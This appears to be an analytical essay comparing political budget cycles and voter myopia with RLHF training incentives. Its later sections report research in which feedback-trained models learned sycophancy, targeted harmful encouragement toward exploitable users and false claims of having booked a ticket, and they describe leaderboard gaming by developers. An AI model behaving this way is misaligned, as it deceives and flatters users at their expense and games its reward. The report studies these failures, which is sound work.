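A government can also please voters by putting off something they dislike. In *Read my lips?*, Fuest, Gründler and colleagues (2024) used qualitative International Monetary Fund records to build an index of tax reforms, covering some 3,200 reforms in 22 countries between 1960 and 2014. Governments tended to postpone tax rate increases until after elections. In a 2021 version, Fuest and colleagues found the pattern clearest for value-added tax and personal income tax, which most voters pay.

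These results fit Afonso and colleagues' finding that revenue hardly changes before European elections. If governments delay a tax rise until after the vote, revenue before the vote stays much as it was, so researchers who looked only at revenue could easily miss the delay. López-Villavicencio and Oriola (2025), in *National elections and sub-national electoral cycles*, did find lower income and wealth tax rates around national elections in the European Union between 1995 and 2022.

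Governments may delay tax rises until after an election for reasons other than winning votes. A parliament near the end of its term may have little time to pass reforms of any kind, while a new government arrives with a programme and a fresh majority. If this explains the delay, tax cuts should also become rarer before elections. Governments that were delaying tax rises to win votes would have no reason to hold back tax cuts.

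### When the government chooses the date

All these studies compare budgets near elections with budgets at other times. The comparison can mislead if the state of the economy or the budget helps determine when the election takes place.

If a prime minister waits for a boom before calling an election, tax revenue will be high and spending on unemployment benefits low, whatever the government intended. Deficits before elections will then look small, and a researcher may miss real manipulation. A prime minister who is already ahead in the polls may also call an early election without needing to spend more to win votes.

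A large deficit can also cause an election, as when a coalition collapses because it cannot agree on how to close the gap. Controlling for growth and unemployment does not completely solve the problem, because a government may act on private forecasts or polls that the researcher never sees.

When the law fixes an election date years ahead, the current economy cannot have determined it. But a country that votes every four years may have an economy that moves in a similar rhythm for other reasons. Using data from many countries reduces this risk of coincidence, because the countries vote in different years.

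Comparing regular elections with early ones helps to separate the explanations. A government that plans its budget around the vote should spend more before a regular election, because it knows the date in advance. If governments instead hold elections when money is plentiful, the link between budgets and elections should be strongest for early elections, because governments are more likely to have chosen those dates.

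Afonso and colleagues compared regular elections with early ones, which they defined as those held at least two quarters before the end of the term. They looked at the quarter of the election and the two before it. Primary spending rose by 0.65 per cent of GDP before regular elections, with a standard error of 0.22. The estimate for early elections was 0.27, with a standard error of 0.32, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They suggest that early elections leave governments too little time to add spending to the budget.

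The contrast between regular and early elections supports the planning explanation, but it does not show that there is no cycle before early elections. Given the standard error, the true effect before early elections could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9 per cent of GDP. That range includes the 0.65 found for regular elections, so the data cannot rule out that the two effects are equal.

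Public employees' pay gives a clearer contrast. It rose by 0.13 per cent of GDP before regular elections, with a standard error of 0.03, and by 0.01 per cent before early ones, with a standard error of 0.05.

De Haan and colleagues dropped every election held earlier or later than planned. This cut their sample to 85 countries, but the estimates barely changed. The deficit still grew by 0.6 per cent of GDP and spending by 0.5 per cent. The result therefore does not seem to come from governments choosing when to hold elections.

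However, in the meta-analysis by Philips, studies that used predetermined elections tended to report slightly smaller effects on spending. Those studies also differed in the countries, periods and methods they used, so this comparison is less reliable than one within a single dataset. Even a regular election can involve some choice, because a prime minister who serves a full term may have considered an early election and decided that the moment was wrong.

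### How large is the effect?

Expressed as shares of GDP, the main estimates are close together.

| Study | Countries and years | Change around elections | Per cent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Svensson | 85 countries, 1975–1995 | Deficit | Almost +1 |
| de Haan and colleagues | 104 emerging and developing, 1993–2022 | Primary deficit | +0.6 |
| de Haan and colleagues | The same | Primary spending | +0.5 |
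| Afonso and colleagues | 27 EU members, 2000–2024 | Primary spending | +0.5 |

Half a per cent of GDP is a little over 1 per cent of primary spending in the European Union, and about 2 per cent in the emerging and developing countries.

The meta-analyses report correlations, which have no fixed value in money, but estimates from the recent studies can be used to convert them roughly into shares of GDP. By Philips's formula, the spending estimate for the European Union corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.065. On that scale, Philips's average of 0.05 for spending would be a little under 0.4 per cent of GDP, and the corrected range of 0.021 to 0.033 in Cazals and Mandon's draft would be roughly 0.15 to 0.25 per cent. For deficits, the same method with the estimate for emerging economies converts Philips's average of −0.11 into about 1 per cent of GDP, before any correction for selective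 reporting. These conversions are approximate because a partial correlation also depends on how much budgets vary for other reasons.

De Haan and colleagues read both meta-analyses as finding effects that are statistically significant but economically small. That describes Philips and the 2016 draft well, but it overstates the published finding of Mandon and Cazals, which does not rule out an average effect of zero.

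The recent studies deserve more weight than a simple average of older ones, because they cover many countries over long periods and allow for budgets that change slowly. De Haan and colleagues also checked their result on regular elections alone. But the recent studies come from a field where both teams found selective reporting, so their estimates may be somewhat too high. A reasonable estimate is that a typical national election adds 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of GDP to spending or borrowing. That is enough to add to public debt if governments never reverse it, but usually too little to cause a visible swing in growth or unemployment.

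## Are voters short-sighted, and do they reward pre-election spending?

Governments spend somewhat more before elections, presumably because they expect votes in return. Discussions of how voters judge governments often conflate three claims: that voters give too much weight to recent events, that they overlook prevention, and that they reward deficits. The evidence supports the first claim, at least in the United States. American voters have not rewarded presidents for spending on disaster prevention, although surveys suggest that they want it. Comparisons across countries mostly find that deficits win no votes.

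### Judging a whole term by its last year

Retrospective voting means judging an incumbent by past results rather than by promises. In American presidential elections, the election-year economy affects the result far more than growth over the whole term. Healy and Lenz (2014) set out to explain why in *Substituting the End for the Whole*. One standard explanation is that voters forget the earlier years. Another is that they consider the latest year the best guide to a president's future performance, which would be reasonable if competence lasts only a while, as in Rogoff's signalling model.

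Healy and Lenz ran more than two dozen national surveys and experiments between March 2010 and July 2012, according to a University of California press release, *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns* (2014). People said they judged a president's economic record by counting all four years about equally, with only a little more weight on recent ones. In the experiments, as Lenz explained in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (2014), participants looked at graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term and then rated the whole record. They gave the final year extra weight, but this extra weight disappeared when they also saw total growth over the term.

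These results count against both standard explanations. The graphs showed every year, so participants had nothing to remember. And if they had thought the last year was more informative than the others, learning the total should not have changed their minds. Healy and Lenz concluded that voters want to judge the total, rarely see it reported, and use the last year instead without noticing.

Suppose incomes grow by 4, 3, 2 and 0 per cent in the four years of one president's term, and by 0, 0, 1 and 3 per cent in another's. Incomes rise by about 9 per cent under the first and 4 per cent under the second, but a voter who goes by the last year will prefer the second president. Psychologists have found the same habit in patients, who remember a colonoscopy mainly by the pain at its worst moment and at its end. Adding a period of mild pain at the end can therefore make them remember the whole procedure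 as less painful.

Lenz found a similar pattern in a poll by YouGov (2012). Respondents rated the American economy on a four-point scale for 2009, 2010, 2011, "these days" and the whole period since 2008. With the other ratings held constant, people who rated the economy "these days" one point higher rated the whole period 0.44 points higher. People who rated 2011 one point higher rated the whole period only 0.15 points higher. Lenz acknowledged that some people may have taken "these days" to include much of Barack Obama's term, and that researchers cannot tell from a poll which opinion caused the other.

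Voters who judge a president by the final year of a term reward luck as well as manipulation. Lenz argues that the state of the economy in any given year is mostly due to chance. If the 2008 financial crisis had come a year later, John McCain might well have beaten Obama. The press release cites other research suggesting that voters who judged all four years would have elected a different president in 1952, 1968 and 2000.

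Not all studies find voters this short-sighted. Hellwig and Marinova (2016), in *When evaluating a president's economic performance, voters look across their entire record*, used a survey of 1,044 Americans from March 2012. They asked about half of them, chosen at random, how the economy had changed over the past year, and asked the rest how it had changed since Obama took office. People knew no more about the past year than about the whole term. On unemployment, 47 per cent were right about the past year and 60 per cent about the term. Assessments of the past year also did not predict voting intentions consistently better than assessments of the whole term. This last result is hard to interpret, because if people answer questions about a whole term from recent impressions, as Healy and Lenz found, both sets of answers would predict votes about equally well.

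Estimates of how quickly economic news loses its effect fall between these positions. In *The effect of economic changes on voters' choices is strong*, Bailey (2021) estimated that the effect halves in about a year and a half and is close to zero after five years. If it kept halving at that rate, growth at the start of a four-year term would count about a sixth as much as growth on election day. This is a forgetting rate of about 46 per cent a year, slightly below the estimates that Findley took from earlier research. Bailey adds that growth over the past five years still affects votes, because even modest growth adds up over time.

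International data are less consistent. Brender and Drazen, in *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects* (2008), studied 74 countries between 1960 and 2003. Growth improved a leader's chances of reelection only in less developed countries and new democracies, and voters there responded to growth over the whole term rather than in the election year. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined 595 elections in 70 countries and found that incumbents gained from growth in the election year, but gained more from the best year of growth in their term. If that is right, a boom early in the term can also win votes, and a government has less reason to time one for the election.

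The bias towards recent events is clearest in experiments, where researchers control what people see. Hart and Matthews (2023), in *Quality Control*, found it again in eleven experiments in which people followed a stream of information about a government's performance. But their participants also used cues sensibly and compared performance against benchmarks, and few simply rewarded good times and punished bad ones. The bias is probably real, but its effect on elections varies. Healy and Lenz removed it by showing people one number, but we would need separate evidence to know whether showing raters the outcomes of an answer would help in the same way.

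### What voters reward after a disaster

Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared how Americans responded to federal spending on disaster relief and on disaster preparedness. Relief pays for damage after a disaster, such as farmers' lost crops. Preparedness spending reduces damage in advance, through flood control, firefighter training or earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of 16.5 billion dollars of damage a year. The federal government spent about 3 billion dollars a year on relief and 195 million on preparedness.

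Healy and Malhotra combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of spending and damage in each county over the three years before each vote. They then estimated

vote share = county effect + year effect + b₁ × damage + b₂ × relief + b₃ × preparedness + b₄ × previous vote share

where vote share is that of the president's party. The county and year effects remove lasting local differences and national swings, so the remaining comparison is whether the party did better in counties where spending had risen more. Spending enters as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so a few counties with very large payments do not dominate the result.

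An increase in relief from 1 dollar to 10 dollars per person raised the party's share of the county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every 27,000 dollars of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Healy and Malhotra thought short-sightedness was an unlikely explanation. Their estimates were similar when they counted only spending in the year before the election. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, nor did they reward especially large ones. Their response depended instead on whether the money went directly to individuals.

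| Type of spending | Effect on vote share (b) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Collective relief, such as debris removal | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.13 | 0.51 |
| Collective preparedness, such as flood control | −0.10 | 0.09 |

Voters did not reward collective relief any more than they rewarded flood control. They may therefore prefer cheques to public goods, whether those goods are provided before or after a disaster. Preparedness money usually pays for public goods, and the estimate for the part paid to individuals is too imprecise to show whether voters would reward it.

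### Fifteen dollars saved for each dollar spent

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what voters lose by this. They measured how damage in a county changed after preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles. Counties that have just had a disaster tend to get more preparedness money, and by chance they also tend to suffer less damage the next time. Healy and Malhotra therefore controlled for earlier damage so that they wouldn't credit the spending with this decline.

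They found that 1 per cent more preparedness spending reduced damage in the next four-year cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged 47 billion dollars per cycle, so the saving was about 49.4 million dollars. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged 670 million dollars, so the extra 1 per cent cost 6.7 million dollars. Each extra dollar spent therefore saved about 7.37 dollars in damage.

That figure covers only one cycle, and a flood barrier lasts longer. To value the later savings, Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4 per cent a year and assumed that the investment loses 6 per cent of its effectiveness a year. Over four years, these reduce the value of a saving by factors of about 1.17 and 1.26. The total is then

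7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15 dollars

Each dollar spent now saves the equivalent of about $5 in the first cycle, $3.40 in the second, $2.30 in the third, and so on.

The 15-dollar figure is rough. The estimate of 0.105 has a standard error of 0.042, which alone gives a range of about 3 to 27 dollars. The figure is also an average over past projects, so the next project will save less if governments pay for the most urgent ones first. But even 3 dollars is well above the dollar spent, so the case for more preparedness does not depend on the exact number.

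### Do voters reject prevention or fail to notice it?

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans directly about disaster prevention. Respondents divided an imaginary 100 million dollars between preparing for disasters and providing relief. They also read about a dam that would reduce flood damage by about 20 million dollars, on a river that flooded once every ten years, and said how likely they were to vote for it at a randomly chosen price of 2, 8 or 14 million dollars.

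Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had experienced disasters were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else, whether experience was measured by people's own accounts or by records of disasters where they lived. More patient people did support preparedness more, so impatience seems to play some part. Learning how effective prevention was and what it cost also changed people's support in the expected direction, and the change was similar across party lines. Bechtel and Mannino suggest that voters may favour relief because they underestimate how well prevention works and overestimate its cost.

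Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, question whether voters favour relief over preparedness. They point out that the median respondent in Bechtel and Mannino's survey gave 48 of the 100 million dollars to preparedness, and that more than 60 per cent supported the dam. But the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

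In their own two national surveys, Gilens and colleagues found that a large majority wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant spending less on relief or other programmes, or paying higher taxes. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Some evidence suggests that respondents meant these answers and weren't just trying to sound responsible. Supporters of prevention often mentioned it before the survey had raised the subject. In real referendums, measures to prevent disasters passed as often as other measures.

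These surveys do not contradict Healy and Malhotra's election results, because survey respondents learn what each candidate did about prevention, which real voters seldom know. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, but a flood that a dam prevented gets no coverage. As Gilens and colleagues note, voters may therefore support prevention even if they don't vote for it. This explanation still needs a direct test, because Healy and Malhotra had no data on media coverage. Even well-informed voters might prefer a payment to themselves over spending on prevention.

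Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. A brief from the 2035 Initiative, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, reports that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief, while legislators assume that the public cares more about relief and are themselves more willing to fund it. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise preparedness, so voters keep hearing little about it.

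### Do deficits win votes?

Brender and Drazen found no evidence that deficits help incumbents in any group of countries, rich or poor, old democracies or new. In developed countries and old democracies, they found that deficits made re-election less likely, whether in the election year or over the whole term. Bonfiglioli and Gancia (2013), in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, list similar results from state and local elections in the United States, Israel and Colombia, where voters sometimes punished loose budgets.

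But Aidt, Veiga and Veiga (2011), in *Election results and opportunistic policies*, found that opportunistic budgets increased the incumbent's margin of victory in 278 Portuguese municipalities between 1979 and 2005. In an earlier version of the study, they also found that incumbents manipulated budgets more when they expected a close race.

Because incumbents tend to spend more when they expect a close race, spending can look useless even when it works. Suppose extra spending adds two points to a mayor's margin. One mayor expects to win by ten points, spends nothing extra and wins by ten. Another expects to win by one point, spends more and wins by three. A researcher who compared the two would see that the spender's margin was seven points smaller. Aidt and colleagues dealt with this by jointly estimating how spending changes the margin and how the expected margin changes spending.

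If weak governments also borrow more at the national level, comparisons across countries could underestimate how much deficits help them. The bias could make a real benefit look like the harm that Brender and Drazen found in developed countries, but only if it were large.

The two studies also measure different things. A municipal budget can win votes through new roads and pavements that residents see every day, while people hear about a national deficit in the news and may worry about it. A bigger margin also doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of re-election, because many of the mayors might have won anyway. *Political budget cycles and election outcomes*, which covers 65 democracies, calls it surprising that so few researchers have asked whether budgets timed for elections help the incumbent. On present evidence, visible local spending can win some votes, but national deficits usually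 do not.

### Why manipulate if it does not pay?

Politicians may be wrong about what wins votes, as legislators apparently are about disaster relief. Bonfiglioli and Gancia offer another explanation, in which nobody makes a mistake. In their model, a government chooses how much effort to make and how much to invest in policies whose benefits come only later. Less investment makes current performance look better. As in Shi and Svensson's model, the government does not know its own ability, and voters take into account the manipulation they expect but cannot see.

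Suppose voters expect every government to add one hidden point to its performance by neglecting the future, and they re-elect any government that beats an average one that has added that point. Suppose also that the combined effect of ability and luck has a standard deviation of two points. A government that adds the expected point has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the same as if no government manipulated and voters knew that. A government that invests properly falls one point short of what voters expect, and its chance drops to about 31 per cent.

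The government therefore gains nothing on average from manipulation, but it would lose votes if it stopped. The former Luxembourg prime minister Jean-Claude Juncker described a similar problem when he said of politicians who adopt the right policies that "we do not know how to get reelected once we have done it".

This explains how a budget cycle can continue even if researchers detect no reward for it. It also means that finding no reward is weak evidence against the theory, because comparing governments that all manipulate as expected cannot show what would happen to one that stopped. But the model predicts that expected manipulation has no effect on votes, whereas Brender and Drazen found that deficits hurt incumbents in older democracies. Perhaps voters there can see the deficit and dislike it, or perhaps weak governments borrow more.

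The model also predicts that uncertainty reduces short-termism. If the standard deviation in the example were four points instead of two, a government that invested properly would have a 40 per cent chance of winning instead of 31, so investing would hurt its chances less. Bonfiglioli and Gancia tested this prediction on data from 20 developed countries between 1975 and 2000. Deficits tended to fall more after the economy had been unusually volatile. They call this evidence preliminary. Volatile periods often include crises, which can force governments to cut deficits for other reasons, although the study controlled for growth and very large deficits.

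More uncertainty can leave the public worse off, because it also weakens a government's reason to work hard and can make it harder for voters to pick able leaders. A ban on re-election removes the reason to neglect the future, but it also removes the reward for effort and the chance to keep a good government. In the model, a ban can help only when politicians gain a great deal from office and long-term policies matter more than effort and the selection of able politicians.

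### Voting without understanding policy

Voters in Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model know what governments are tempted to do. The essay *Seemingly Irrational Voting* instead considers a voter who does not know which policies work, which parts of life politicians can affect, or which experts to trust. It argues that this voter's best strategy is to re-elect the government if life has improved over the past term and to vote against it otherwise.

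Voters who use this strategy will make many individual mistakes, since some bad governments are lucky and some good ones are not. But they don't need to understand policy, and a persuasive politician cannot talk them out of the strategy. If everyone voted this way, a government's best way to win re-election would be to improve most people's lives while in office. The writer concedes a serious problem, which is that a government can also do things that improve life now and make it worse later, and does not claim to know whether this makes the strategy irrational.

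There is some evidence that people vote partly on their own finances. Healy, Persson and Snowberg, in *Digging into the Pocketbook*, matched Swedish income records to an election survey. They found that voters who appeared from the survey to be judging the national economy were voting just as much on their own finances.

The strategy works less well if voters misjudge what governments control. *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Political Influence* (Caplan, Crampton and colleagues, 2013) compares the public's and experts' answers to the same questions about political influence. It finds frequent and large biases, with the public generally overestimating how much influence political actors have. Voters who overestimate this influence will react too strongly to good and bad times that the government did not cause. They will also react more strongly to a boom that it did cause, which gives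 governments more reason to create one before an election.

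## How far does training on ratings resemble seeking re-election?

Whether we should expect RLHF to produce anything like a political business cycle depends on how closely its parts match those of an election.

| In an election | In training on ratings | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Rater | A paid rater does not live with the result |
| Incumbent | Model | A politician plans, while training selects what scored well |
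| Election | Rating | Elections come every few years, ratings with every answer |
| Deferred cost, such as a tax rise after the vote | Later consequence, such as harm from bad advice | The harm may never affect a later rating |

### A constant tilt, not a cycle

In Nordhaus's theory, a government slows the economy after an election so that it can create another boom before the next election. Standard RLHF has no equivalent of this slowdown period, because it scores every answer.

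Dubois's two-period model can be extended to a government that faces a vote in every period and looks no further than the next one. With the same numbers as before, the government would raise inflation by half a point each time. Output would stay half a point above normal and never slump, while inflation kept climbing. If AI training works the same way, we would expect a constant tilt towards whatever raters reward.

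Ratings restrain a model less than elections restrain a government in one respect. A government that looked further ahead would avoid overstimulating the economy before an election, because voters would later blame it for the inflation. By contrast, a bad answer usually harms one user, and the next rater judges a new answer. The harm affects training only if the developer finds out about it and uses that information.

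### Who lives with the result?

*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) assumes that voters judge a government mainly by its record over the term just ending. Such voters have already felt some of the harmful effects of its early decisions, whereas a paid rater sees only a conversation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a well-known set of ratings. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves, but they did not then have to act on the advice.

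Ordinary users do live with the results of an answer, but they usually rate it before they know what those results will be. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked eight people to rate their chatbot conversations immediately and again about 44 hours later, when an email suggested that they might have acted on the answer. In 71 pairs of ratings, trust fell 32 times and rose eight times. This is weak evidence, because most of the conversations were about homework and trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly. The chance that at least one of the five would do so by luck is roughly one in five.

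The gap between earlier and later ratings can be much larger when a model has been trained on immediate approval. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a shopping experiment in which participants rated such a model 3.74 out of 5 before they learned whether the product met their needs, and 2.65 afterwards. By design, the chatbot knew things about the products that the customer could not see. The experiment shows that a large gap is possible, but not how common one is.

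### Planning and selection

Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve for easier money almost a year before the 1972 election. Training on ratings differs because it reinforces whatever scored well, without any such foresight.

Bad behaviour may not require foresight. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, modelled RLHF as a contest between two populations of models, in which each model either behaves as people intend or doesn't. A behaviour spreads if it earns more than its population's average. Both populations end up behaving as intended if the judge is impartial, but if the judge systematically favours one, the other ends up misbehaving. The game is very simple, but it produces this misbehaviour without anyone planning ahead.

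Selection can reinforce only what a model produces during training, so it should produce short tricks more easily than long schemes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on feedback from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had rarely shown it. Training over as many as ten steps did not make the behaviour significantly worse than training over one or two. The researchers attributed this to unstable training, so better methods might still produce longer schemes.

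The lack of planning also makes Shi and Svensson's theory a better fit than Rogoff and Sibert's. In Rogoff and Sibert's theory, a tax cut reveals competence because less competent governments weigh the harm of copying it and decide not to. An AI model in training makes no such calculation, and a weak one can learn to sound as confident as a strong one. Shi and Svensson's theory requires only that some voters see government services but not the debt that funds them, much as a rater sees a reassuring answer but not the error in it.

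The company that trains the model does plan. It decides which ratings to collect and which version to release and when, so for some purposes the company resembles the incumbent more closely than the model does.

### One policy for everyone, or an answer for each user

A model can tell two users opposite things without either finding out. Governments would find this harder, because everyone in a country faces the same inflation rate, and when governments direct roads or cheques at particular groups, other voters can often see them doing it.

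Models adapt to the person they are talking to. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested personal advice using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Giving a model a memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. These results do not show that training on ratings caused the agreement.

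Williams and colleagues tested the effect of training directly, though only with simulated users. When only 2 per cent of the users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and gave such encouragement only to them. It treated everyone else properly, so the problem would not have been visible in an average over all users.

As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. Paid raters therefore resemble an electorate judging one public policy, although they don't experience its harmful effects. Users do experience them, but a model can adapt to each user.

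*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) likens the incentives in RLHF to those of the late Qin court in ancient China, with the reward model in place of the ruler's will. A courtier has one ruler to please and can study that ruler closely. The court is probably the better comparison for a model that remembers its user, and the election for a model trained on the pooled judgments of strangers.

Training also has no equivalent of an opposition party. In standard RLHF the competing answers usually come from the same model, so no rival gains by pointing out an answer's hidden drawbacks. However, a dissatisfied user can switch to another company's model at any time, while a voter has to live under whichever government wins.

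### What many raters change

Pooling many judgments removes some errors and leaves others. Suppose that answer A is truly worse than answer B by 0.2 on some scale of usefulness. All raters share a bias of 0.3 in A's favour, perhaps because A is more flattering. Each rater also makes an individual error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. To a given rater, A's lead over B is then

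−0.2 + 0.3 + individual error = 0.1 + individual error

The individual errors partly cancel when many people rate the same pair. The standard deviation of the average error is 1 divided by the square root of the number of raters.

| Number of raters | Standard deviation of the average error | Chance that the worse answer wins | The same chance without the shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54% | 42% |
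| 100 | 0.1 | 84% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

A single rater is only slightly more likely to choose A, the worse answer, than B. The average of 10,000 raters favors A almost every time, because averaging cancels their individual errors but not the bias they share. Without that bias, the average would almost always favor B.

More raters help only if the average bias is smaller than the true difference between the answers. If half the raters had the bias of 0.3 and the other half had none, the average bias would be 0.15. A would then trail by 0.05, and 10,000 raters would almost certainly choose B. Adding raters with different biases can therefore help more than adding more of the same kind.

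A reward model usually pools judgments of many different pairs of answers, rather than 10,000 people's judgments of one pair. If raters chose the worse but more flattering answer in 54 per cent of the pairs that offered one, the Bradley–Terry formula would give that answer a lead of about 0.16 points. This small lead favours the worse answer, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training can enlarge it.

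Elections pool judgments in the same way. Millions of votes cancel out individual mistakes, but not a habit that most voters share, such as judging a four-year term by its last year.

### Do raters share a bias?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a shared preference for agreement in three sets of human ratings, using a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers, usually from different models. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set of ratings from five countries designed to study differences in values.

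Much of this preference was reasonable. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters favoured agreement by more than 14 points when the user had made a correct factual claim. Cases where the user was wrong are a better test. On mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while those in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 2.3 points.

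These figures are evidence that raters share a bias toward flattery in some settings, but not that people generally like flattery. The bias seems to depend on who the raters are, what they rate and what the developer asks them to judge.

### Why a rater may not check

Raters could reduce some of these errors by checking answers carefully, but they have little reason to when each rating is one among many. Downs made the same argument about voters. If a victory for the better party would be worth 10,000 dollars to a voter who has one chance in ten million of casting the deciding vote, information that guaranteed the right choice would be worth a tenth of a cent to that voter.

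Downs concluded that it is irrational for most citizens to gather political information for voting beyond what reaches them anyway through the news and conversation. He called this rational ignorance. Everyone in the majority would benefit from a well-informed electorate, whether or not they had informed themselves. Downs allowed for exceptions, such as people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close election or want to influence other people's votes.

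A user who rates an AI's answer is in a similar position to a voter, since one thumbs-up barely changes a model that millions of people use. But the user has more reason to check the facts. Someone who finds out that a medicine is dangerous can avoid taking it, whereas knowing which party is better does a voter little good unless others vote the same way. Even after finding the error, though, the user has little reason to go back and correct the rating.

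Rational ignorance applies less directly to paid raters, because a developer can pay them to check. It can also give them more time and reference material, and test them on questions with known answers. How much they know when they rate therefore depends partly on how much the developer spends.

### Developers can change the electorate

A democratic government has to win over its existing voters, under rules it usually cannot change alone. Unlike an electoral reformer, a developer that notices a harmful bias in its ratings can replace its raters, rewrite their instructions, give experts more weight or stop using a signal altogether. The differences between the three sets of ratings suggest that such choices matter.

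But developers also compete for approval themselves. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes. Every major AI company uses it, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 model. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the platform called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also tightened its rules. The published votes showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

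A company can also gain from a contest without tailoring a model to it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few favoured companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. Such a contest is much more like an election than ordinary training is, because the result is public and the company can prepare for it.

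### Five predictions

The comparison with elections leads to five testable predictions. The first four also follow from the more general idea that training hard on any imperfect measure exploits its flaws, so confirming them would not show that elections are an especially good comparison. The fifth is closer to the political theory because it depends on a public contest.

1. Training on immediate approval tilts a model towards what raters can see at once, such as a confident tone or agreement, and away from what shows only later, such as whether advice worked. Researchers need to compare the model before and after this training, since it may already have picked up flattery from its original training text. The prediction would be wrong if later outcomes improved as reliably as ratings did. A tilt that regularly appeared and disappeared under unchanged training would count against the claim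 that it is constant.

2. The tilt is smaller where raters can check an answer before they rate it, just as Shi and Svensson's budget cycle is smaller when more voters are informed. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and give only one group of raters the relevant facts. An equal tilt in both copies would count against the prediction.

3. The tilt grows with optimization pressure. If the gap between ratings and later outcomes stayed the same or narrowed as developers increased the pressure by lowering the penalty weight β, the prediction would fail. The political theory is less clear here, since Wang, Bohn and Veiga found that a stronger desire for office does not always produce a larger deficit.

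4. Restricting one way of winning approval pushes the tilt into another. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model learned to claim falsely that it had booked a ticket. When the researchers filtered such conversations out of the training data, the model instead learned to talk users out of booking. Evidence against displacement would be a restriction that removed one bad behaviour without increasing any other. Researchers should list the alternatives in advance, because otherwise a supporter could always say that they had looked in the wrong place.

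5. Companies tune models more strongly for approval around public contests. The Llama 4 case suggested this prediction, so it cannot also serve as the test. Researchers would need to compare other contest entries with the versions that the same companies gave customers at about the same time. If the entries were no longer, more flattering or more heavily formatted than the customer versions, the prediction would fail. It would also fail if any differences were just as large when no contest was near.

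## How does training enlarge a small bias among raters?

If a reward model scores flattering answers slightly higher, training can make a model flatter users more often than its raters would have chosen. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia work out when this happens and how large the effect is. They treat the reward model as fixed and assume that training finds the best trade-off between scoring highly and staying close to the starting model.

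### Reweighting the starting model

In RLHF, the penalty weight β controls this trade-off. It is easier here to use its inverse, k = 1/β, so that a larger k means more optimization pressure. (Shapira and colleagues write β for what is k here.) The best possible trained model is then

P(trained model gives y) = P(starting model gives y) × exp(k × r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the score of answer y. Z is the average of exp(k × r) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

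Every other model scores lower than the reweighted one on the quantity that training maximises. The gap is 1/k times the other model's KL divergence from the reweighted one, which is positive whenever the two models differ.

In this ideal form, training only changes the probabilities of answers the starting model could already give. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7 at k = 1 and about 55 at k = 4.

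Now take any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not, such as agreeing with a user's false claim. Let g be 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then

change in the behaviour's frequency = covariance of g and exp(k × r) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour have larger weights, on average, than answers that do not. The behaviour becomes more common in exactly those cases. The result holds at any level of pressure, and it applies to a confident tone or a long answer as much as to flattery.

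For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

shift = p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

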